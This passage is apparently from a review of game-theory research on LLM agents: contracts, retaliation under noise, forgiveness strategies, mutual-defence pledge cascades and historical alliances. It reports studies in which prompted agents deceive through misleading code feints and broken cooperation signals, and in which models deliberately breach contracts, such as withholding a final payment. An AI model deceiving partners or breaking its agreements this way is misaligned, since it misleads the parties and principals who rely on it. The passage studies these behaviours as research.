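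Misreadings by the judge don't explain this. On those boards, agents used about 2.6 contract-covered tiles per game under either kind of contract, but they needed four. They had to arrange the rest as they went along, and agents with an ordinary-language contract did so only half as often as those with a code contract. They cited the contract as a reason for 94% of the trades they turned down, compared with 74% under the code version. The vague contract seems to have given them a false sense of being covered.

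Code contracts helped most when one partner was unreliable. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B played each other on the boards where both needed help. Without a contract, Qwen broke all 31 of its promises when GPT-4.1 moved first, and GPT-4.1 scored 0. With a code contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 54 points.

On the boards where only one agent needed help, the weaker agent gained most from code contracts, scoring 68% more than without one. Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts that divided the points for finishing, sometimes very unequally. In one negotiation, the stronger copy of GPT-4.1 demanded 20 points for its help, and the two settled on 18 for the stronger copy and none for the weaker. Across these contracts, ultimatums by the stronger agent were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points. The weaker agent had signed in every case, so it had at least seen the unequal terms.

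### Programs that models write for each other

The program equilibria described earlier need no court or judge, because each agent reads the other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether language models can make use of this. One test covered only reading code. Models were shown one of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and the programs' names disguised. Models did worse on programs that use randomness, which is a problem for designs like the grounded bot that depend on a biased coin.

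In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds on their behalf. Both sides then looked at the results and each other's code and wrote new programs. They repeated this ten times in each of ten runs. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

The honest agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses in the other side's code, and only they often used feints, which are programs written mainly to mislead a reader. Even so, they did not outscore their opponents by much.

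In the first round, the programs relied heavily on inspecting the opponent's code, but code inspection dropped sharply after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which, unlike the program equilibria in the theory, don't depend on reading the opponent's code. The agents had found a strategy that worked and written it into their programs, each of which bound its author for only ten moves.

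In a long-run simulation, a Prisoner's Dilemma population could settle with everyone under honest instructions or everyone under deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, where agents collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximizers always took over. The experiment varied the agents' instructions but let every agent read code, so it can't show how much reading code added. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also had a model write programs in response to a partner's code, but in purely cooperative games, where agents have no reason to betray each other.

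### Mistakes and breaches

None of the binding agreements above was seriously tested against errors. The closest case is the model that judged moves under Wyse and colleagues' ordinary-language contracts. It approved 1,155 moves, three of them wrongly, each time confusing a tile with a nearby one in the contract. This count excludes any moves that the contract covered but the judge wrongly refused. After a wrong approval, the paying agent lost one chip, worth 5 points, and the rules triggered no response from the other side.

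The code contracts had one harsh clause. An agent that owed a chip it didn't have scored 0 for the whole game, even if it had made an honest miscalculation. This should rarely happen, since agents started with 14 chips and promised only one or two tiles. But the agents did miscalculate. In one negotiation, GPT-4.1 offered a red chip for a blue tile, and its partner caught the error before they signed.

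Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, built a simulation with plenty of noise, but nothing in it enforces the contracts. A caterer agrees to deliver meals over 11 weeks while ingredient prices change at random, stock spoils and shipments arrive short. The customer sees only what the caterer delivers. Here is how the experiments compare:

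| Experiment | What bound the agents | Could it fire by mistake? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Payments all players had accepted | No, it used the real moves | Automatic payment |
| Wyse and colleagues, code | Automatic chip transfers | Only if the agreed terms were wrong | Score of 0 if the payer had no chip |
| Wyse and colleagues, ordinary language | Transfers approved by a judge model | Yes, 3 of 1,155 approvals | Judge orders the transfer |
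| *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* | A program, for ten moves | Only through a fault in the program | The other program's reply, then a rewrite |
| Sajja and colleagues | Nothing | No device, but bad luck could look like a breach | Each agent's free choice |

None of these studies combines an enforced commitment, a response that hurts both sides and a trigger that is sometimes wrong. They also leave out agents that bind themselves to a threat without the other's consent, and pledges to defend a third agent. Wyse and colleagues' game could test some of this with modest changes. The judge could misreport one move in twenty, and agents could commit in advance to withhold all their chips after a breach. The researchers list renegotiation and different penalties as future work.

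Sajja and colleagues studied how unbound agents respond to a breach by pairing Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol with fixed-policy programs in 4,860 games. When the program was set to comply until it detected a violation, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the 90% rate when it played the customer, and it typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the suppliers'.

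Telling the agents not to breach first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. A principal can therefore get much of the restraint it wants from an instruction. But the other side can't see that instruction and has no guarantee that it will stay in place.

When a partner cheated from the start, the models nearly always responded in kind. Models playing customers did so in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games, and models playing suppliers always did eventually. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 at first kept buying ingredients for customers who never paid and lost 19.6 on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at once and lost nothing.

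Stopping at once worked because those customers were cheating. Some shortfalls had another cause. A supplier program designed to comply still missed its obligations in 2.8% of games. The customer program paired with it was designed to permanently stop paying after any violation. It couldn't detect whether ingredients had spoiled, and it couldn't check with the supplier because the rules allowed no messages after signing.

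## How can one mistake start a run of tit-for-tat retaliation?

Two agents that both play tit-for-tat can go on punishing each other long after a single mistake. Each is responding to a real defection, so neither has a reason to stop under its own rule. The retaliation stays the same size, however, and the conflict grows only if the replies are, on balance, larger than the actions that provoked them.

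Tit-for-tat became famous by winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, and language models have ended up with variants of it when writing programs to play each other. The arithmetic of retaliation is the same whether an agent follows tit-for-tat out of habit or because a contract forces it to.

### One error, move by move

In this example, A and B repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma from before, and A defects by mistake in round 2:

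| Round | A | B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat, and a mistake leads A to defect in round 2 while B cooperates. In round 3 each copies the other's last move, so B defects and A cooperates. They keep taking turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) calls this a "long vendetta".

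Only another error can break the pattern, and it may make matters worse. Suppose A is due to cooperate and B is due to defect. If B cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. But if A defects by mistake, which is equally likely, they go on copying each other's defections for 1 point a round.

To find the long-run result, it helps to follow one chain of copied moves. A's move in round 1 determines B's move in round 2, which determines A's move in round 3, and so on. B's first move starts a second chain, and the two chains never affect each other. Let ε be the probability that a move comes out wrong. If the current move in a chain is cooperative with probability *c*, the next one is cooperative with probability

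(1 − ε)*c* + ε(1 − *c*).

This equals *c* only when *c* is one half. If play starts with intended cooperation, the probability of cooperation after *n* moves is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ, which approaches one half for any nonzero error rate, however small. Since the chains are independent, all four outcomes of the game become equally likely, and the average payoff falls from 3 to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

The error rate only affects how quickly this happens. With 1% errors, the agents still cooperate 68% of the time in round 50 and 57% in round 100. With 10% errors, they are down to 55% by round 10. Agents can also misread each other's moves. For tit-for-tat, the long-run result is the same, because an agent that mistakenly sees a defection defects in the next round.

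Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) showed that even very rare errors badly damage tit-for-tat's performance. When Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament with noise, tit-for-tat did rather poorly, while strategies that returned more cooperation than they received did well. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, found that noise also lowered cooperation among people whose partners followed strict tit-for-tat.

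### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it also cooperates after some defections, chosen at random. Molander proposed this kind of generosity in 1985, and Nowak and Sigmund developed the idea in 1992.

The right amount of forgiveness depends on what a partner could gain by abusing it. If an agent forgives each defection with probability *q*, its partner can defect once and then go back to cooperating. The partner gets 5 for the defection, then 3 in the next round if the agent forgives it and 0 if not, for an expected total of 5 + 3*q*. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned 6, so the partner gains nothing by defecting as long as *q* is at most one third. This limit is stricter than the one needed to deter a partner that always defects, which averages 1 + 4*q* per round and exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation only if *q*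 is above one half.

For other payoffs, let *R* be the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection, *T* the payoff of a lone defector and *S* the payoff of its victim. The most an agent can safely forgive is the smaller of

1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these are 1/3 and 1/2. The grounded bot's coin had the same limit of 1/3, for the same reason.

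Forgiving one defection in three repairs most of the damage. An error provokes a retaliation with probability two thirds, and each retaliation provokes another with the same probability, so each error leads to two retaliations on average. With a 1% error rate, about 3% of moves are therefore defections. The exact cooperation rate *c* satisfies *c* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*), where ε is the error rate and *q* is the probability of forgiving a defection. This gives 97.1% cooperation, with an average payoff of 2.97. With 10% errors, the agents cooperate 79% of the time and average 2.74.

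A strategy that forgives too often can be exploited. If *q* is one half, a partner that defects every other round averages 3.25, more than it would get by cooperating. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, is even easier to exploit this way. With the payoffs used here, the same partner never triggers retaliation and averages 4, although *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes tit-for-two-tats as much more forgiving than tit-for-tat under noise and still resistant to exploitation. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that generous tit-for-tat handles this trade-off by forgiving at random, so a partner can't tell which defections will go unpunished.

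Forgiveness can also give way to defection. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) considers fixed rules that remember only the last round, with rare errors. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, since that ends the runs of retaliation. But the best reply to an agent that always cooperates is to always defect.

An agent with many partners may need to be more generous than these formulas suggest. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* that reciprocity requires more forgiveness when an agent's dealings with one partner affect its dealings with another.

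### Accepting punishment, or starting again

Contrite tit-for-tat stops the retaliation without random forgiveness, because the agent that defected by mistake accepts one punishment. Each agent starts in good standing, loses it by defecting without provocation, and regains it by cooperating. An agent defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. If A defects by mistake, B defects once in return and keeps its good standing. A cooperates in that round, which restores its own good standing, and doesn't retaliate for B's defection, so both then cooperate again.

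Contrition works only if the agents agree on who was at fault. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B defects and considers itself justified. A sees an unprovoked attack and defects too, and, as Boerlijst and colleagues show, the two go back to retaliating against each other. The misdated payment was an error of this kind. Each firm's rule treated the other firm as the offender, so contrition would not have helped either of them. They would have needed a shared, accurate record of the payment.

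Under win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, an agent cooperates if both sides made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed, regardless of who was at fault. After A's mistake the moves differ, so both agents defect in the next round. Those moves match, so both cooperate in the round after that. The weakness of this strategy is that an agent using it cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects. With these payoffs, that partner alternates between 5 and 1, for an average of 3, which is what it would earn by cooperating.

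| Rule, used by both agents | After a mistaken move | After a misread move | Average for a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | alternating retaliation until the next error | the same | 1 |
| Generous, forgiving one third | two retaliations on average | the same | 2.33 |
| Contrite | one retaliation | alternating retaliation until the next error | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | one round of mutual defection | one stray defection, then one round of mutual defection | 3 |

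Boerlijst and colleagues also construct a variant, Prudent Pavlov, that recovers from both kinds of error. For agents with commitment devices, though, any such remedy has to be in the rule from the start, because a contract that specifies plain tit-for-tat will continue the retaliation even when a free agent could decide that something has gone wrong and stop.

### When retaliation grows

Under tit-for-tat, retaliation can continue for many rounds, but each retaliation is no worse than the first. The losses still add up, because the pair scores a total of 5 points instead of 6 in every round of alternating retaliation.

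Retaliation can grow only if the agents can choose how hard to hit back. Suppose A answers any harm with *r* times as much harm, and B answers with *s* times as much. After one reply from each side, the harm is *rs* times what it was. If *rs* is less than 1, the retaliation dies out. If *rs* equals 1, the same harms repeat forever, as in tit-for-tat. If *rs* is greater than 1, each round is worse than the last.

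One restrained agent may not be enough to stop escalation. If A answers with 120% of the harm it received and B with 90%, the harm grows by 8% with each exchange (one reply from each agent) and doubles in about nine exchanges. It would shrink only if B answered with less than about 83%. Harm can also grow when neither agent is aggressive. If both intend to reply in exact proportion but each overestimates the harm it received by 10%, the harm grows by 21% with each exchange, and after ten exchanges it is nearly seven times that of the original incident.

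An exchange that dies out can still do a lot of harm. If each agent retaliates with 80% of the harm it just received, the total harm, including the original incident, adds up to five times that of the incident alone.

The purchasing agents retaliated far out of proportion to a payment that seemed a few minutes late, and the conflict ended quickly only because the firms then had no business left to lose. A cap on the size of each retaliation would have stopped this escalation.

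The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson studied the same problem for arms races in the 1930s. In his model, *x* and *y* are two countries' levels of armament, and they change over time according to

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*
d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*.

The coefficients *a* and *b* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, while *m* and *n* measure how strongly the costs of its own weapons hold each country back. The terms *g* and *h* stand for grievances that would make each country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The arms race settles down if *mn* is greater than *ab*, so that restraint outweighs reaction. If *ab* is greater, any disturbance that raises both sides' armaments grows without limit. This is the same condition as before. If the second country added one unit and then held its stock fixed, the first would eventually add *a*/*m* units. If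 the roles were reversed, the second would add *b*/*n* units. The product of these two ratios has to be below 1 for the race to settle down.

The model also shows how an incident can matter more in some systems than in others. If *m* and *n* are both 1 and the grievances are zero, two unarmed countries stay unarmed until an incident leads both to arm slightly. When *a* and *b* are 0.5, half of that increase is gone after 1.4 units of time. When they are 0.9, this takes 6.9 units. When they are 1.1, the increase instead doubles every 6.9 units. With positive grievances, arms in the last case would grow without limit even without an incident, so an incident would only affect the timing.

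Richardson's equations are crude because they let armaments grow forever, while real countries run out of money. Richardson described them as what people would do if they didn't stop to think. That description fits two agents bound by automatic rules, so the size of each reply matters more for them than for agents that can reconsider.

### How language models handle errors

The first relevant experiments come close to testing bound agents. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers turned these strategies into fixed programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, and in some matches each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

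Without noise, cooperative strategies from both models averaged between 2.6 and 3 points a round against each other. With noise, GPT-4o's strategies averaged 2.61 to 2.74, depending on the prompt, close to the 2.74 that generous tit-for-tat would earn. Claude's fell to about 2.05 under two of the three prompts, below plain tit-for-tat's 2.25. Claude's averaged 2.51 under the third prompt, which described a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, before introducing the game. Both models are long out of date, but the gap shows that a strategy can seem perfectly cooperative until the first error occurs.

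Noise also helped aggressive agents. Willis and colleagues simulated populations in which higher-scoring agents gradually replaced the others, starting with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents. When the agents used strategies that Claude had written, critiqued and revised, aggressive agents took over in 16% of runs without noise and 37% with it. The researchers suggest that agents have less reason to punish a defection that might be an accident, so a mildly aggressive agent can defect more without being punished.

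Talking may help an agent tell an accident from an attack. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, play 30 rounds with a 10% chance that any move would flip. In some games, the agents could send each other non-binding messages. For agents told only to maximize their own payoff, messages raised the probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22.

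Without messages, these agents were harsher than tit-for-tat. Two-tits-for-tat, which answers each defection with two, was among the standard strategies that best matched their play. If two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, both are defecting two rounds later, and they continue until further errors intervene. In one game without messages, an agent defected deliberately, describing the move as a calculated risk to test its opponent. The two agents' moves stopped matching, and then both defected permanently. In a comparable game with messages, one agent announced a defection but said it hoped to cooperate afterwards, and both cooperated again in the next round.

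The same messages also help deceptive agents. Agents instructed to deceive failed to follow through on 84% of their signals to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for the payoff maximizers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their partners could respond by defecting. In a four-player game with a shared resource, where the others couldn't exclude a cheat, one deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 a round with messages and 3.76 without.

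These agents could only cooperate or defect, so we can't calculate a response ratio like the ones above from these experiments. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used a market game in which two firms choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the price for both. Agents running on Gemini Pro settled on the cooperative output of 3.75 each. The researchers then made one firm raise its output to 5.625. The other agent responded with 5.0, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have maximized its immediate profit, so it gave up some profit to punish the first firm. When the researchers cut the first firm's output to 2.5 as an "apology", the agent immediately returned to 3.75.

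The betrayal departed from the cooperative level by 1.875 and the reply by 1.25, or two thirds as much. If two agents both replied this way, their retaliation would fade quickly. But this result comes from a single scripted test. The model may also have been following advice to retaliate, since the researchers' sample prompt for cooperative play in another game told the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one.

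### Apologies and compensation

An agent gives up nothing by apologizing in words, so its partner has reason to doubt the apology. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* modeled agreements that noise can break and found that forgiveness can survive in a population if apologies are sincere. In that model, apologizing lowers the apologizer's payoff.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies with four commercial models, each paired with a copy of itself. The researchers told both agents how the previous round had supposedly ended, let each decide whether to apologize, and then asked for their next moves. In one version, an agent that apologized could also take over some of the other's penalty points. These are the results when the first agent had supposedly defected against a cooperator, with 30 trials per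 model:

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Followed by mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 |

For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation seems to restore cooperation reliably. When Gemini apologized without compensation, the apologizing agent cooperated 99% of the time, but its victim cooperated only 46% of the time. Claude's apologies were followed by mutual cooperation more often without compensation (9 of 16) than with it. With Mistral, the agent that paid compensation often cooperated, but its victim almost never did. In another condition, where one copy of Mistral had exploited the other, both copies apologized and then both defected in all 30 trials.

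The models chose when to offer compensation, so these figures don't show that it caused the cooperation that followed. The prompt also told the first agent that it had chosen to defect, so the agents had no accident to explain. Each trial ended after one more move, before a run of retaliation could develop. A test closer to the problem would flip some moves at random over many rounds and let agents compensate each other for the damage.

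### The effect of a prompt's layout

Results like these can depend on details that seem unimportant. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of GPT-5.2 the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximizing player in different formats. The copies cooperated in 98.2% of moves over ten rounds when the description was a paragraph of plain prose, but in 23.0% when it was a descriptive bullet list. The largest gap between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

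Part of the gap came from the agents' reactions to each other. The same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when two copies played each other, compared with an average of 27 points against fixed programs. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini but reduced it for DeepSeek.

The format of an agent's memory seems to matter much less. Ye and colleagues presented the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-5.2, at 6.2 points. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported similar findings earlier in the year, but it came from the same team and used the same game, so it isn't independent confirmation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues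 (2025) found that cooperation also changed with the language of the prompt. It also changed when they multiplied every payoff by the same number, even though this leaves the incentives unchanged.

None of these audits tested recovery from errors. But changing the prompt's layout affected cooperation much more than messages affected Gemma's return to cooperation in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment. The 0.09 and 0.22 figures may therefore not hold even for the same model if the prompt is reformatted.

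## When do mutual-defence pledges spread a clash between two agents?

Mutual-defence pledges tend to spread a clash when each attacked agent brings in more than one new agent on average. Such a pledge commits an agent to act against whoever attacks its partner, and an agent that does so becomes a target for the other side's partners. The conflict can therefore grow even when every reply is mild, whereas a conflict confined to two agents grows only if the replies get larger.

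### One mistake among six agents

Suppose six firms trade through purchasing agents, A to F, and hold deposits for one another. Four pairs have exchanged pledges: B with C, A with D, C with E, and D with F. Each pledge says that if anyone harms the partner, the agent will freeze the offender's deposit. Then this happens:

1. A cancels B's order by mistake.
2. C, B's partner, freezes A's deposit.
3. D, A's partner, freezes C's deposit.
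4. E, C's partner, freezes D's deposit.
5. F, D's partner, freezes E's deposit.

All six agents are now in the conflict, though only A made a mistake. E and F may never have dealt with A or B. The list shows only the agents that join, but the pledges also oblige the agents already involved to keep acting. For instance, B has to freeze D's deposit after step 3. The conflict stops widening at F because no other agent is left to join.

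### A model of how far it spreads

A simple branching model illustrates when a cascade like this keeps going in a larger network. Each attacked agent has *k* partners that have not yet joined. Each partner acts on its pledge with probability *p*, which may be below 1 because a partner can miss the attack or lack the means to respond. The other side retaliates against every agent that joins, whose own partners may then join too.

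Each attacked agent therefore brings in *kp* new agents on average. If *kp* is 1 or less, the cascade always dies out, unless exactly one partner joins every time. If *kp* is above 1, the cascade may keep growing until the network runs out of uncommitted partners.

Let *q* be the probability that the cascade dies out. Each partner of the first victim either stays out, with probability 1 − *p*, or joins and starts a smaller cascade, which dies out with probability *q*. This has to go well for all *k* partners, so

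*q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)ᵏ.

The answer is the smallest solution from 0 to 1. For three partners at 0.5, it is √5 − 2, or about 0.24. For two partners at 0.4, the only solution in that range is 1.

| | 3 partners, *p* = 0.5 | 2 partners, *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| New agents per attacked agent | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that nobody joins | 12.5% | 36% |
| Chance that the cascade dies out | 24% | 100% |

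A cascade that dies out can still be large. If each agent has two partners and each partner joins with probability 0.4, an average of four agents join, and about 12% of the time at least ten do. The 24% probability of dying out is also too high, because it counts only the cascade on B's side. A's partners can join too once someone strikes A, and if A also has three partners, the probability that both cascades die out falls to about 15%.

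The arrangement of the pledges matters as much as their number. In a large random network where each agent has four partners, a cascade that doesn't die out early at *p* = 0.5 draws in about 85% of all agents. If the same agents instead form closed blocs of five, with pledges between all members of a bloc, each agent still has four partners, but a clash between two blocs can involve at most ten agents. Agents with pledges in more than one bloc are dangerous because they can spread the clash to other blocs.

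The model also assumes that partners decide independently, which may be wrong for AI agents that run the same software or read the same faulty data. Suppose instead that each victim's three partners all join half the time and all stay out the other half. An average of 1.5 partners still join, but the cascade now dies out 62% of the time instead of 24%. A clash is less likely to spread, but when it does, three partners join at once.

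There seems to be little formal work on this question. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments could cascade through a network, citing Xia and Conitzer (2010). That paper, *Stackelberg Voting Games*, is about elections in which people vote one after another, each knowing the earlier votes and the later voters' preferences. It proves that strategic voting in sequence can elect a candidate who would lose all but one of its head-to-head contests. This shows that a series of sensible moves, each fixed before the next, can end badly. However, the result involves no pledges, accidents or retaliation, and in the paper's simulations, on average, more voters preferred the sequential winner to the truthful-voting winner than the reverse. The paper therefore doesn't establish that commitments could cascade, though the warning may well be right.

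### What the pledge covers

The mistake reached all six agents because the pledges covered any harm. Suppose they had covered only unprovoked attacks, meaning attacks that don't respond to an earlier one. C would still have frozen A's deposit, since B had done nothing to A. But C's freeze would have been a response to A's action, so D would not have had to defend A, and the conflict would have stopped at three agents.

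This works only if D knows what A did to B. If D's records show only the freeze on A's deposit, D will act against C. E then has to know that C had moved against A, or it will join too. In the model, every pledge after the first round now takes effect only if the partner also lacks the record of the earlier attack. With three partners at 0.5, the average stays below 1 as long as partners lack that record less than two thirds of the time. Contrite tit-for-tat also depended on shared records but was less tolerant of gaps in them, since a single disagreement was enough to restart the retaliation.

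Another wording cancels the pledge to any partner that struck first. D again owes A nothing. Read literally, though, the clause also removes C's protection, because C struck A when A had never attacked C. E would then stay out even if an unrelated agent attacked C, whereas a pledge against unprovoked attacks would oblige E to help. C can foresee this and may refuse to sign a pledge with B. An exception for strikes made under a pledge would restore C's protection, but it would also bring E back into the conflict if D joined because of a missing record.

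Defence treaties between states draw similar lines. Some require a partner to help only if the other side started the fighting, and others have no such condition. None of the wordings above helps A, because its mistake looks exactly like an unprovoked attack. To spare A, the pledge would have to exclude errors, but a frozen deposit or a cancelled order doesn't show whether it was an error or an attack.

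### Pledges deter attacks but not accidents

The case for pledges is that they make deliberate attacks unprofitable. An agent planning to attack B has to expect *kp* strikes from B's partners. If the attacker gains *g* from the attack and loses *L* from each strike, it expects a net loss when *kpL* is greater than *g*.

The same product, *kp*, determines whether a cascade spreads, so adding partners to strengthen deterrence also pushes the network towards the threshold. If *kp* has to stay below 1, each strike must do the attacker more harm than it gains from the attack, and harsh strikes make every accident more damaging. Limiting the pledge to unprovoked attacks can avoid this problem, because partners still retaliate at full strength against the original attacker, but pledges later in the chain are mostly not triggered.

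A larger threat from C wouldn't have prevented A's mistake, because A never decided to attack. The pledge does have some influence before an accident, because a firm that knows a stray cancellation could start a conflict has a reason to test its agent more carefully. But careful firms still have accidents, and when one happens the pledge can only add to the damage.

Whether pledges are worthwhile then depends on how common accidents are. Suppose that without pledges there would be ten deliberate attacks a year, each harming one agent, and that pledges deter nine of them. With two partners at 0.4, the remaining attack harms five agents on average, so pledges cut the number harmed from ten to five. If there are also ten accidents a year, pledges raise the number harmed from 20 to 55, although a principal that counted only the attacks would consider them a great success. The break-even point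 is 1.25 accidents a year.

### What alliances between states have done

Governments have exchanged defence pledges for centuries, and the evidence that these deter attacks is fairly good. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds reported a deterrent effect in 2003, and she and Jesse Johnson later examined defence agreements from 1816 to 2001. According to Rice University's summary, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), countries with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second finding is relevant because critics of alliances often worry that protection will make a state reckless.

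Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers, by contrast, found evidence that alliances do not prevent war, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015). Leeds and Johnson replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that the deterrent effect still appears under many of their critics' changes to the research design. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* uses a formal model to identify cases that both sides should have excluded, then reanalyses their data. The results suggest that alliances deter when the two states involved have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke when they don't. If this carries over to software, mutual-defence pledges may provoke rather than deter when newly deployed agents are involved, because those agents have no history with anyone.

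These studies mostly examine whether a dispute starts, while the network problem concerns what happens afterwards. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* describes a trade-off in which a promise of support can discourage an attack but may embolden allies to escalate if one comes anyway. It also argues that unreliable alliances can discourage war, presumably because a state is careful when it doubts its ally, a doubt that a commitment device removes.

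In practice, allies have had a good deal of freedom. Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* examined several decades of American conflicts and found that alliances had drawn the United States into far fewer of them than many observers assume. In the model's terms, *p* was low. This is reassuring about treaties, which leave the final decision to a government, but it is weak evidence about pledges that software carries out.

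### Chain-ganging and 1914

The First World War is the standard example of alliances spreading a war. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that great powers of similar strength can't risk losing an ally, so they follow even a reckless one into war. If Austria-Hungary fought, Germany had to fight too, or it would be left alone in the middle of Europe. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this "chain-ganging", after prisoners chained together who all fall when one stumbles. Waltz also described the opposite failure, buck-passing, in which each power leaves the fighting to others, as in the late 1930s.

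Christensen and Snyder argue that similar alliances failed in opposite ways because leaders held different beliefs about attack and defence. Before 1914, most leaders mistakenly expected a quick, decisive offensive, so they feared an ally might collapse unless help came at once. After years of trench warfare, leaders in the 1930s also mistakenly expected defenders to hold out, so they thought they could safely wait.

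The belief in fast offensives shaped the war plans. An earlier German plan had combined a limited attack on Russia with a defensive line against France, which might have kept a war in Eastern Europe. The Schlieffen Plan replaced it with an immediate attack meant to knock France out of the war, even if the quarrel was with Russia. Russia's general staff had wanted to finish mobilizing before attacking Germany, but came to fear that France would fall first. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it was ready and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel, made the most limited commitment and at first planned to send only about four divisions.

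It is much less clear that the pledges themselves spread the war. In November 1912, Austria mobilized part of its army during a crisis over Serbia. The French leader Raymond Poincaré gave Russia's ambassador an almost unconditional pledge that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". Russia took a few precautions and waited, partly because its military stocks were too low for a war. France's defence minister complained that the response was weak. Despite the alliances and the alarming mobilization, no cascade followed because the Russian government could decide against one.

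Waltz also explains 1914 by interests. Germany would have feared Austria's collapse with or without a treaty, so its entry into the war reflected an inclination to fight more than a commitment device. The Schlieffen Plan was closer to a commitment device, because it ensured that a limited war in the east would immediately become a war among all the great powers.

Historians disagree about how much of the escalation in 1914 was intended. Christensen and Snyder see the war largely as a spiral in which alliances turned local disputes into global ones, though they accept that deterrence also failed in some respects. Fritz Fischer put much more weight on Germany's own aims. According to Christensen and Snyder, even Fischer's followers accept that Germany didn't want a world war and stumbled into one through misguided attempts to make itself secure. Cause and effect are also disputed, since the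 offensive war plans may have produced the tight alliances. Even if the war's size was unintended, all of these accounts agree that Austria attacked Serbia on purpose, so 1914 is an imperfect guide to what a misdated payment could do.

### The Greenland simulation

Language-model agents can also face the opposite problem, where each member of an alliance waits for another to act. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) models the dispute over Greenland, which the United States has sought to acquire from its NATO ally Denmark. Its theory concerns when other members would help resist pressure from the strongest one.

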